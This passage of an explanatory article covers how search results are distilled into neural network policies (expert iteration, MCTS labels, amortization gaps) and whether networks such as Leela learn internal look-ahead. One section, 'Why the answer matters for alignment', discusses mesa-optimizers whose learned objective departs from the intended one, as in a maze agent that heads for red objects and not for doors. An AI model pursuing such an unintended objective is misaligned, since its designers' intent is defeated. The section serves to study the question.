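# Search distilled into a policy, and whether it can replace search inside a neural network

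## Two ways to choose an action: searching now or having learned from search

A program that has to choose an action, such as a chess move, can search at the moment of decision or rely on what it learned in training. In search, also called lookahead, the program generates possible futures, evaluates them and uses the results to pick an action. A program that relies on training uses a policy, a function that takes in a situation and returns a probability for each possible action. The policy is now usually a neural network, which computes these probabilities in a single pass.

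Engineers can combine the two methods by running a slow search on many positions, recording its choices, and training a network to predict them. Training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system is called distillation. Expert iteration, the training cycle behind DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, repeats distillation many times, using each new network to guide the next round of search.

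A network trained to predict the choices of an external search can play well without that search, and it is not obvious why. It may have stored a vast number of good responses, or it may have learned to run a small search internally because that was the best way to predict the external search's choices. How much of the benefit of search a policy can capture, and how it behaves in situations that training never covered, depend partly on which of these happened.

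### One position, decided twice

A chess puzzle from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

Suppose a search program is given the position. It first tries a quiet move, follows the likely replies, and finds no win. It then tries knight to g6. After a pawn captures the knight, White is a knight down, and a program that stopped there would reject the move. But one move deeper, the rook reaches h4 and wins the game, so the program raises the score for knight to g6 to a certain win and plays it. This cycle of proposing candidates, predicting their outcomes, scoring them, and choosing by score is called the selection loop, and it is the core of search.

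The loop takes a lot of computation. With thirty legal moves at every turn, looking just three moves ahead (counting each side's move separately) means searching 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play. Strong programs reduce the computation with two learned shortcuts. A policy suggests which moves are worth searching, and a value network estimates how well the game will turn out from a given position, so the search doesn't have to play every line to its end.

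Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on the AlphaZero pattern, without search. The network receives the board, passes it through fifteen layers and gives a probability for every legal move. In this puzzle, it gives knight to g6 the highest probability, although no code outside the network examined the pawn capture or the rook move. Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle that a smaller and weaker version of Leela could solve, so a crude visual pattern is an unlikely explanation, though a subtle one remains possible.

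### Direct and amortized optimization

The general name for the second way of deciding is amortized optimization. A program that must repeatedly solve similar problems can learn to predict the solutions instead of computing each one from scratch. Amos's *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* (2023) puts the gain in speed at many orders of magnitude. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the large computation is done once, in training, and its use is spread over later decisions.

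Beren Millidge brought the idea into discussions of AI safety with a post titled *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer, in his terms, applies its computing power to the situation in front of it. For a situation s and a measure U of how good an action's results are, it computes

a*(s) = the action a that maximizes U(s, a).

Tree search in chess is the standard example. An amortized optimizer never solves this problem at decision time. Its designers collect a data set D of situations with good solutions, choose a family of functions f with adjustable parameters φ, and look for

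φ* = the parameters φ that minimize the average over D of L(a*(s), f_φ(s)),

where L measures how far the function's answer lies from the recorded solution. From then on, deciding means evaluating f. Many systems do both, and Millidge names AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a case where learned predictions start off a direct search and shorten it.

He also claims that the two would give different results even with unlimited computing power. The direct optimizer would find the best action, while the amortized one would find the best possible prediction of the solutions, given its data. If the search that produced the data regularly overlooks some kind of long combination, a network that imitates it perfectly will overlook it too. Millidge's own example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contain no such book, so a better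 model of the data only gives a better imitation of today's speculation.

A reader who replied to the post pointed out that this argument holds the data fixed. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward, more computing power mostly provides more experience, and an agent with unlimited experience would have encountered the outcomes that a direct optimizer finds. The objection is fairly strong for policies trained on search, since a longer search produces better labels. Millidge's claim is therefore sound for a fixed data set but much weaker for a training cycle that keeps improving its own data.

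### When the learned function is itself a searcher

The harder dispute is over what the function f does between input and output. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied the vocabulary for it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible network parameters. If training produces a network that also fits the definition, the network is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", the counterpart of *meta*), and the objective it uses to choose among outputs is its mesa-objective. The programmers never write down the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training found that performed well.

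The definition depends on a system's internal computation, not its behaviour. Hubinger told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that he and his colleagues defined optimization "in a very mechanistic way". A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm to do so; the human who designed it did the optimizing. Similarly, AlphaZero's tree search does not make its network a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote that search. The network would qualify only if training had given it explicit internal search, meaning a selection loop within its own computation that scores options against an objective. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search into its structure, and suggest that an ordinary network with enough capacity might learn something similar on its own.

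Millidge expects a powerful internal optimizer to be quite hard to build, though he says he is uncertain. He writes that direct optimizers typically need many iterations, while current networks have a fixed number of layers, no recurrence (feeding results back in for another round) and no support for branching.

One reader of the post replied that even this was too confident, because nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires. Information in a feed-forward network runs once from input to output, but the reader argued that the space of such networks is large and rich enough that it might well contain a direct optimizer. The same reader thought that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest that something close to search already happens within a single pass. Another reader disagreed, arguing that with so much training, heuristics could add up to goal-directed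 behaviour without any search.

Skilled imitation of search proves little about whether a network itself searches. Calling a function "amortized" describes where it came from and how much computation it takes to use, which doesn't settle what the function computes. A fifteen-layer network can't perform an unlimited search, but it might perform a short one, and only evidence about particular networks can show whether they do.

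### Three hypotheses about what the network has learned

The simplest hypothesis is that the network holds many heuristics, which are learned responses to features of the current board. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to play a fork from its geometry alone. In the puzzle, a knight that can land near the enemy king and a rook that can move to the edge of the board might together raise the probability of knight to g6, without anything in the network representing the checkmate.

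On the partial look-ahead hypothesis, the network represents the rook's arrival on h4 and uses it to favour the knight move now, but has no general procedure for comparing lines of play. This internal use of information about future moves is called learned look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues studied look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether Leela compares several, which is what they would call search.

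The selection-loop hypothesis adds that the network compares candidates. It generates them, predicts where each leads, scores the results and chooses based on the scores. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a similar standard for planning. An agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They don't specify what form the prediction must take, so an agent can meet the standard without a separate model of its world.

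There are cases in between these. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela's network considers several move sequences, and that how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. Considering two lines is more than following one, but less than scoring both on a common scale and choosing by the result. A single network could also use heuristics in quiet positions and look-ahead in sharp ones.

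If the network uses only heuristics, its play should fall furthest behind real search in positions that require exact calculation, where two similar-looking boards can need opposite moves. A network with partial look-ahead should handle short forced lines, such as the one in the puzzle, but still struggle when several defences need checking. A network that runs a selection loop should come closer to a real search of similar size, and should improve when given more steps.

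That last prediction is one of three behavioural marks of planning that Guez, Mirza and colleagues proposed in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019): generalizing across a huge space of situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra thinking time. They chose a behavioural standard deliberately, asking whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues would have to look inside the network before answering. The extra-time test works on recurrent networks, which can run for more steps, but not on Leela's policy network, which always runs exactly fifteen layers.

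Playing strength alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a network searches internally. A network with enough heuristics could match a shallow search on ordinary positions, and one that searches badly could lose to one with good heuristics.

Look-ahead and heuristics lead to more clearly different predictions about the network's internal activity. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two nearly identical boards, copy the activity for one square from the altered board's run into the other, and check whether the chosen move changes. If the network looks ahead, patching h4, where the rook will land two moves after the knight's, should reduce its preference for knight to g6 far more than patching most other squares. Heuristics that respond only to the present board give no reason to expect h4 to matter so much, or to expect that a simple classifier could identify the coming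 rook move from the network's activity.

A network that runs a selection loop should also represent moves it ends up rejecting, with something that works as a score for each. Raising a rejected move's score should make the network play it. The network should also use the same mechanism to compare candidates in any position, since a separate comparison learned for each familiar type of position would again be a heuristic.

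This kind of evidence also needs care, because a network's look-ahead can work without determining the move it plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found puzzles where the winning move ranks first in Leela's middle layers, but the final layers replace it with another, usually safer, move.

In unfamiliar cases, heuristics should fail where a familiar pattern suggests the wrong action. Partial lookahead should work well on lines like those in training and badly on others. A selection loop should generalize best, because it judges a new option by its predicted results and doesn't need to remember similar ones, but it can only be as good as its predictions and scores are in the new setting. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses four types of board unlike the training data to test a chess network trained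 by imitation. One test is whether the network still produces legal moves, which requires a grasp of the rules but no lookahead. Larger problems of a known kind are a more informative test. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) extended a network trained on that box-pushing puzzle to levels much bigger than any in its training.

### Why the answer matters for alignment

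A selection loop has an objective, and it can pursue that objective in new situations by means that never appeared in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. If the agent's internal objective is to reach something red, then in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it will navigate efficiently to a red object rather than to the door its designers intended. An agent that relies on a set of learned responses may instead just turn the wrong way and get stuck.

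Millidge's argument that amortized systems are relatively safe depends on this difference. He expects them to behave in new situations much as they did before, while a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart from its past behaviour without limit. That expectation would be less reliable for a network that had learned to search internally, and he acknowledges that people could therefore overestimate such a system's safety.

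But finding no search loop in a network would not show that it is safe. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. An agent made of heuristics might also head competently for the red objects if its maze-solving heuristics generalised and had all come to depend on the colour.

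## How search results are trained into a policy

In 2017, two groups independently developed much the same method for training a policy on search results. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. DeepMind used its version for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, and then for AlphaZero. In all these systems, programmers wrote the search, and training gave the network only a short summary of what each search found.

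### Expert iteration step by step

Anthony and colleagues call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. Each cycle of their algorithm has four steps:

1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records a target, such as the move it would play.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to these pairs of positions and targets.
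4. The program builds the new apprentice into the search, which gives a stronger expert for the next cycle.

Without step 4, this would be ordinary imitation learning, where the expert doesn't improve. With it, the apprentice guides the search toward promising moves, and in later versions it also estimates who is winning. In Hex, a search guided by a trained apprentice won 97 percent of its games against the same search without one, although running the network made it about half as fast. Doubling the length of the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56 percent.

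The expert searches each position separately and retains nothing for the next, while the apprentice generalizes from the expert's results to positions that have not been searched. Progress in each cycle therefore depends on how much better the expert plays than the apprentice used in its search, and on how much of that advantage the next apprentice learns.

### How the search divides its simulations

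Both groups used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of future positions through repeated simulations and visits promising moves most often. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in AlphaGo Zero. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position the tree doesn't yet contain. The network evaluates that new position once, giving a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The program then updates the average value of every move along the path.

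At each position s already in the tree, the simulation takes the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, from the point of view of the player to move. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy gives the move before any search. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken the move, and the sum under the square root is the total over all moves b from s. The constant c_puct sets the weight of exploration relative to the values found so far. A move with a high prior gets early visits, but its exploration bonus shrinks with each visit, so in a long search the choice depends mainly on Q.

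Take an invented position with three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c_puct be 1, and suppose that the first 16 simulations went 12 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C, with average values of 0, 0.36 and 0.20. The scores are then:

- A: 0 + 0.6 × 4/13 ≈ 0.18
- B: 0.36 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.66
- C: 0.20 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.40

The next simulation goes to B, even though the policy gives A the highest probability. Suppose that after 100 simulations the counts are 15, 80 and 5. The search then picks B instead of A. Silver and colleagues report that the search usually picks much stronger moves than the raw policy (the network playing without search), so they treat MCTS as an operator that takes in a policy and returns a better one.

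### The label and the loss

The visit counts become the training label. For each move,

π(a) is proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the label favours the most visited move. At τ = 1 the label is simply each move's share of the simulations, here (0.15, 0.80, 0.05). At τ = 0.5, B's share would rise to about 0.96. AlphaGo Zero also used these probabilities to choose its moves in training games. It drew at random from them at τ = 1 for the first 30 moves, which kept the games varied, and then always played the most visited move.

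For every position the program stores the position s, the label π and the result of the game z. The result is +1 if the player to move at s went on to win and −1 if that player lost. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) present in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, also allows 0 for a draw. Given s, the network produces move probabilities p and a value v, and training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the loss

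l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared term penalizes errors in predicting the winner. In the middle term, π·log p is the sum over all moves a of π(a) times the natural logarithm of p(a). With its minus sign, this is the cross-entropy between label and policy, which is smallest when p equals π. The last term is a weight penalty that discourages overfitting, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and c is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

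AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move, and a new network replaced the best one so far in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against it. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and dropped the test, updating a single network continually. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which still trains on labels produced by search but searches with a learned model of what each move leads to, so it doesn't need the rules of the game.

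### One update with numbers

In the invented position, the policy is p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the label is π = (0.15, 0.80, 0.05). The cross-entropy is

−(0.15 × ln 0.6 + 0.80 × ln 0.3 + 0.05 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.077 + 0.963 + 0.115 = 1.155.

Almost all of it comes from B, the move the search favoured and the policy had underrated. Training can't bring the figure below about 0.613, the score of a policy that matches the label perfectly, because the label divides its weight among three moves.

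The network gives each move a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − π, which here is (0.45, −0.50, 0.05). Training moves against the gradient, so A's logit falls, B's rises and C's falls slightly. Subtracting the whole gradient from the logits would change the policy to about (0.39, 0.51, 0.10), making B the preferred move, and lower the cross-entropy to about 0.80. In practice, training changes the logits through weights that all positions share, so the same update also shifts the policy in similar positions, which can make it better or worse there.

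A received three times as many visits as C, even though the search estimated A's value at 0 and C's at 0.20, because the policy initially gave A a higher probability. A label based on visit counts therefore reflects both the values found by the search and the policy's initial probabilities.

The label also omits how the search reached its conclusion. The search ran one hundred simulations, each with its own line of play and evaluation, but the label contains only three numbers. Anthony and colleagues put the record of a whole search in Hex at well under a kilobyte. In the chess puzzle from the previous section, the label would put most of its weight on knight to g6 and contain nothing about the pawn capture or the rook's move to h4. If the game continued that way, the position after the capture would enter the data as a separate example, labelled with the rook move, but nothing in the data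 would connect the two examples. (Training a language model on its own successful written reasoning differs because the text includes the intermediate steps.) The network is never shown that line as a reason for choosing the knight move, so if it represents the rook move while making that choice, it must have developed the representation because it helped to predict the label.

### What the Hex experiments found

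In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite edges. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board. Before running the full cycle, they tested how well a network could imitate a fixed search. This search ran 10,000 simulations per move, used no network, and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

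Two networks learned from the same 100,000 searched positions, one from chosen-move targets, where the label is the move the search played, and the other from visit-count targets. They predicted the search's move about equally well, with reported error rates of 47.0 percent for chosen moves and 47.7 percent for visit counts. These figures may actually be accuracies, because the reported error rates for the top three guesses are higher, which is impossible for true error rates. The network trained on visit counts was still stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo, and a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57 percent.

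Anthony and colleagues' explanation is that visit counts indicate how serious a mistake is. If the search splits its visits 51 to 49 between two good moves, a label that records only the chosen move marks the runner-up as completely wrong, while a visit-count label gives the two moves nearly equal weight. Training on visit counts therefore lets the network trade some accuracy where the choice barely matters for accuracy where it is critical. Visit counts also suit the next search, which will use the policy's probabilities for every move, including those the current expert never plays.

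Three further rounds of data, with 100,000 positions in each, added another 120 Elo. The positions now came from the apprentice's own play, and the search still labeled them. An imitator's small mistakes lead it into positions that its teacher would have avoided, so it helps to have the teacher's answers for those positions. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of having four times as much data.

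The final apprentice won 87 of 162 games (54 percent) against the search it had learned to imitate. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 61 percent, which suggests that a single network evaluation played about as well as a search of 10,000 simulations. That search was weak, though, because it judged positions by random playouts, which is a crude method. When the researchers put the apprentice inside the search, the combination won 97 percent of its games against the plain search, as mentioned above. The apprentice alone had only matched the plain search, so adding search still improved its play a great deal.

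They then compared the full cycle with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes moves from won games more likely and uses no search. Starting from the same network, expert iteration produced stronger policies faster, with little variation between runs. In a longer run that also trained a value network, later apprentices comfortably outplayed experts from earlier in training. The final program, using search, won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move.

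### Why later policies beat earlier searches

An apprentice without search can beat an expert with it, even though each apprentice only imitates its expert, because each search builds on what the network learned from previous searches. Suppose a search looks exactly three moves ahead and the network stores its results perfectly. After one cycle, the network's estimate for a position reflects the next three moves. The next search looks three moves ahead and applies that estimate where it stops, so its results reflect six moves. After ten cycles, the network's estimates reflect thirty moves, although no single search went beyond three.

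Real networks learn the search results imperfectly in each cycle, but the mechanism is the same. Once the network has learned that the position before knight to g6 is winning, a search that begins two moves earlier can stop at that position instead of continuing to the checkmate. Training on the result of this search teaches the network to play towards that position, and a later search can then start from further back.

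It also helps that the value network learns from final results, which can lie far beyond the reach of any search. The policy also fits labels from a very large number of searches at once, so accurate labels from similar positions can outweigh a chance error in one search. Errors common to every search don't average out, and the prior may carry them into the next search.

In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) ran expert iteration on Hex with three kinds of search as the expert. Small differences in the strength of the search grew over training into large differences between the policies when they played without search.

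A network could improve over repeated cycles of search and training either by storing the searches' conclusions as patterns or by partly recomputing them by looking ahead, and we can't tell which from the gains alone.

### What the visit counts approximate

The selection formula in MCTS began as a hand-made rule, but it turns out to solve a recognizable problem. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximate the probabilities y that maximize

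Σ_a q(a)·y(a) − λ · Σ_a p(a)·log(p(a)/y(a)).

Here q(a) is the search's value estimate for move a, and p is the network's policy as before. The first sum is the average value of a move drawn from y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far y has moved from p. The search thus looks for moves of high value but pays a penalty for departing from the policy. The size of the penalty is

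λ = c_puct · √N / (k + N),

where N is the total number of simulations and k is the number of legal moves. This shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on its own values and less on the policy.

The connection comes from rewriting the selection score. Let y(a) be the current visit share, (1 + N(a))/(k + N), with one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. The score then becomes

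score(a) = q(a) + λ·p(a)/y(a),

which is the derivative of the objective with respect to y(a). Each new simulation therefore goes to the move where extra weight would raise the objective fastest.

At the maximum all the scores must be equal, since otherwise shifting some weight from a low-scoring move to a high-scoring one would raise the objective further. Frankston and Howard (2026) give a short derivation of this in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. The invented search behaves in this way. After 16 simulations the scores of A, B and C were 0.18, 0.66 and 0.40. After 100, if the average values stay the same, they are 0.38, 0.40 and 0.37. Writing α for the common score and solving for y gives the optimum:

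y*(a) = λ·p(a) / (α − q(a)),

with α set so that the probabilities add up to one. For the invented position this gives about (0.15, 0.80, 0.05), in line with the visit counts.

If y* stays constant during the search, every visit share is within (k − 1)/(k + N) of its value in y*, or about 0.02 for three moves and 100 simulations. In a real search the value estimates keep changing, so y* changes too, and the visit shares lag behind it.

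The approximation is worst in short searches. Grill and colleagues modified MuZero to use y* in place of visit counts and tested it on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. With 5 simulations per move, the modified version did much better, and most of the improvement came from using y* as the training label. Five visits spread over as many as 18 actions make a very coarse label, since most actions get no visit. With 50 simulations, the choice of label made no noticeable difference. Frankston and Howard used the formula throughout the tree, which let them drop the usual selection rule. On Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, their networks matched conventionally trained ones in about a third of the training time.

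### The point at which search would change nothing

Expert iteration uses the result of each search as the prior for the next. Suppose the network learns the label in the invented position perfectly and the value estimates stay the same. The next search then starts from (0.15, 0.80, 0.05), and the formula gives about (0.03, 0.95, 0.02). Another cycle gives about (0.01, 0.99, 0.01), so the search corrects the policy less each time.

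The corrections stop when the search returns the policy it was given. Setting y* equal to p in the formula gives

p(a) = λ·p(a) / (α − q(a)).

For any move with a probability above zero, both sides can be divided by p(a), which leaves α − q(a) = λ, or

q(a) = α − λ.

The right-hand side is the same for every move, so at this fixed point all the moves that the policy still plays have equal estimated value. Conversely, if their estimated values are equal, the search returns the policy unchanged. For example, a policy that splits its choice 70 to 30 between two moves of equal estimated value would keep that split.

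A policy at the fixed point would have gained the whole benefit of the search that trained it. The fixed-point condition concerns only the network's outputs, so it doesn't require the network to search internally. It also doesn't guarantee perfect play. The values are the search's estimates, and a longer search might revise them and start improving the policy again. The policy might also have lost a better move because the move's probability fell too low for the search to try it. Given the move's true value, the formula could restore it even from a tiny prior, but the search has to visit the move to estimate that value. AlphaGo Zero guards against this in training by mixing 25 percent random noise into the prior at the current position.

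In measured training runs, networks move towards the fixed point without reaching it. Anthony and colleagues took networks from three stages of one run on 9×9 Hex and measured how much an 800-simulation MCTS added to each. The gain was 481 Elo near the start, 244 about halfway and 171 at the end, with error margins of around 30 points. Part of the decline may be an artefact of the matches, which covered every legal opening move. Many of these moves strongly favour one side, which compresses rating differences, possibly more between players good enough to exploit the advantage. On a 13×13 board, MCTS still added 269 points to a fully trained network. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was about 2,100 points weaker than the full program.

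Several assumptions in the argument fail in practice. These networks give every legal move some probability, so where moves differ in value, the policy can approach the fixed point but never reach it. The labels also keep some weight on bad moves. In a two-choice example by Frankston and Howard, the worse option's share of the simulations falls only as 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so halving that share takes four times as many simulations. The noise added to make the search try neglected moves also pushes the labels away from the policy, even when all the moves have equal value. Training covers only the positions that come up in self-play, so a policy could be at the fixed point in those positions and far from it elsewhere.

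The most demanding assumption is that the network can reproduce the search's answer in every position. Silver and colleagues describe training as projecting the search's policy back onto the functions the network can represent, and that projection can lose information. If some of the search's answers take more computation than the network's fixed number of layers can perform, the search will correct the policy in those positions in every cycle, and the network will never fully learn the correction.

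## What a fixed amount of computation per move can represent

Perfect play does not require search at the moment of decision. Let Q*(s, a) be the exact value of taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly afterwards. A policy that always picks the action with the highest Q* gets the full benefit of unlimited lookahead without looking ahead at all. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard rule, the Bellman equation, that ties these values together. When each action has one definite result,

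Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(f(s, a), a′).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, f(s, a) is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor, just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Repeatedly substituting the formula for the Q* on the right amounts to a search of unlimited depth. A program that already has the value on the left can skip that search. Chess programs do this in endings with seven or fewer pieces, where tables give the exact result of every position.

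Go has too many positions to list in a table. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements. A network instead has to approximate the values of positions with a limited number of parameters and compute each answer in a fixed number of layers. How much accuracy this loses depends on how complicated the values are and on whether training can find a good approximation.

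### Simple rules with complicated values

Dong and colleagues built a problem with simple rules and a very complicated best policy. Each state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Action 0 removes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. Ignoring carries, this flips the digit in place H. The agent earns roughly one point whenever the first digit is 1.

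Filling the number with ones therefore increases the reward. The best policy checks digit H + 1, which is about to move into place H, and takes action 1 if that digit is 0. The reward arrives about H steps later.

The graph of the rules for each action has at most three straight pieces. The best policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, or about two million for H = 20, because it depends on such a fine digit. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92 percent of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers would then need exponentially many neurons. Search doesn't need such a large network because it works from the rules. Even if the search looks only k steps ahead and then uses a value function, that function can have about 2^k times fewer pieces.

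Extra layers would help too. A network with about H layers could shift the digits once per layer and then read the one that matters, using only a few neurons in each layer. It would follow a single possible future without comparing it with others, so it would have look-ahead but no selection loop.

To see how common such problems are, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 problems at random, with a horizon of ten steps and at most four pieces in the rules for each action. In 8.6 percent of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator that tended to produce more jagged rules, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 percent of problems.

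They then trained a network on one of the jagged problems with DQN, a standard method that learns action-values. It fell short of near-optimal reward even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million training runs through the problem, while adding three steps of planning was enough to reach it. Dong and colleagues see this as a sign that the network could not represent the answer. But the best policy had only 765 pieces, and a single hidden layer of that size can produce more than 16,000. The network therefore had room for the policy, though not for the roughly 40,000 pieces of the exact action-values DQN was trying to learn. At least part of the failure came from the training method.

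They also looked for realistic tasks where the limit matters and found none. On several simulated robot tasks, a large enough network with enough training matched the best known performance. Planning made learning faster but added nothing once training had converged. Robot control may depend less on exact calculation than chess does, so this result may not apply to board games.

### The amortization gap

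Let J(s, y) measure how good an answer y is in situation s. For a policy, y is a probability distribution over actions. The amortization gap of a network f in that situation is

gap(s) = max over y of J(s, y) − J(s, f(s)),

where y ranges over all the answers the network's output format allows. The gap is the loss from using the learned answer instead of optimizing afresh.

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) measured this amortization gap in networks that learn to generate images from short codes. For each image, an encoder network predicts a distribution over the codes that could have produced it. A slower program can instead fit the distribution to each image separately. The separate fits scored higher by 1.34 natural-log units of probability for handwritten digits, 4.22 for pictures of clothing and 37.47 for simplified colour photographs.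 For the clothing and the photographs, the amortization gap was larger than the loss from restricting the distribution to a simple shape.

The gap has several possible causes, which a standard decomposition from learning theory separates. Let G(f) be the average gap of a function f over all situations. Among the functions the network can represent, let f₁ be the best over all situations and f₂ the best on the training data, and let f₃ be the one that training actually finds. Then

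G(f₃) = G(f₁) + [G(f₂) − G(f₁)] + [G(f₃) − G(f₂)].

The terms on the right are the losses from limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimization, in that order. Cremer and colleagues found evidence of a capacity loss. Enlarging the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units cut the gap on the clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09. But the data loss can grow as the capacity loss shrinks. On new images, a larger encoder overfitted and did clearly worse than a model that used its extra parameters for a more flexible distribution. For this reason, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the encoder. Self-play can generate new positions indefinitely, so for game-playing policies the data loss should matter mainly in rare positions.

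Refining the network's answer for each individual case can also narrow the gap, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes.

*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap in reinforcement learning, using policies that control simulated robots. The policy network gives the mean and spread of a distribution over movements, and a value network estimates how well each movement will turn out. The objective J is the average of these estimates plus a bonus for keeping the distribution broad. At each of 100 states that the policy had reached, the researchers started from the policy network's distribution and improved it with 100 small steps up the gradient of J. They used the increase in J as their estimate of the gap.

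The gaps were small compared with the objective, and closing them made a negligible difference to the performance of trained policies, but it helped during training. Marino and colleagues also built a policy network that takes its current answer and the gradient of J and revises the answer, repeating this five times per decision. It matched or beat the ordinary policy on every task, probably in large part because it explored better. On one task they trained with one, two and five revisions, and more revisions generally improved performance and narrowed the gap. The stronger optimizer also exploited errors in the value network, so they had to make the value estimates more pessimistic.

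However, lookahead could add a lot even when this gap is small. Marino and colleagues judged every answer with the same value network, which had learned to predict the future in a single pass. If that network doesn't predict a fall ten steps away, optimizing against its estimates won't reveal it. Tree search can also correct the values, because it examines later positions, and it still strengthened the fully trained Hex networks described earlier.

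### How layers limit consecutive steps

Some answers require many sequential steps of computation, and the number of layers in a network limits how many it can perform. The theory is most developed for transformers, the type of network used in language models and in the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied. A transformer processes all parts of its input at once, and each layer can combine information across them, but a step that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer.

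Theorists have shown that circuits in a class called TC⁰ can closely approximate transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes these circuits as having fixed depth and a width that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Their gates switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot decide, for graphs of every size, whether a path connects two given points, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, fixed-depth transformers can't do it either. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that extra width helps little, since a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input.

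Only a little extra depth is necessary, though. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to networks of parallel computers, which can find connections in a graph using a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) shows that logarithmic depth is enough for a family of such problems and that, if a conjecture about parallel computing holds, it is also necessary for transformers of limited width.

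### Looking many steps ahead in a few layers

The method behind these results is path doubling. Imagine nine rooms in a row, A to I, each with a door to the next. A program that explores one door at a time takes eight steps to find that I is reachable from A. The doubling method starts by recording every pair of rooms that are at most one door apart. In each round, it then links two rooms i and j if there is some room k such that it has already linked i to k and k to j:

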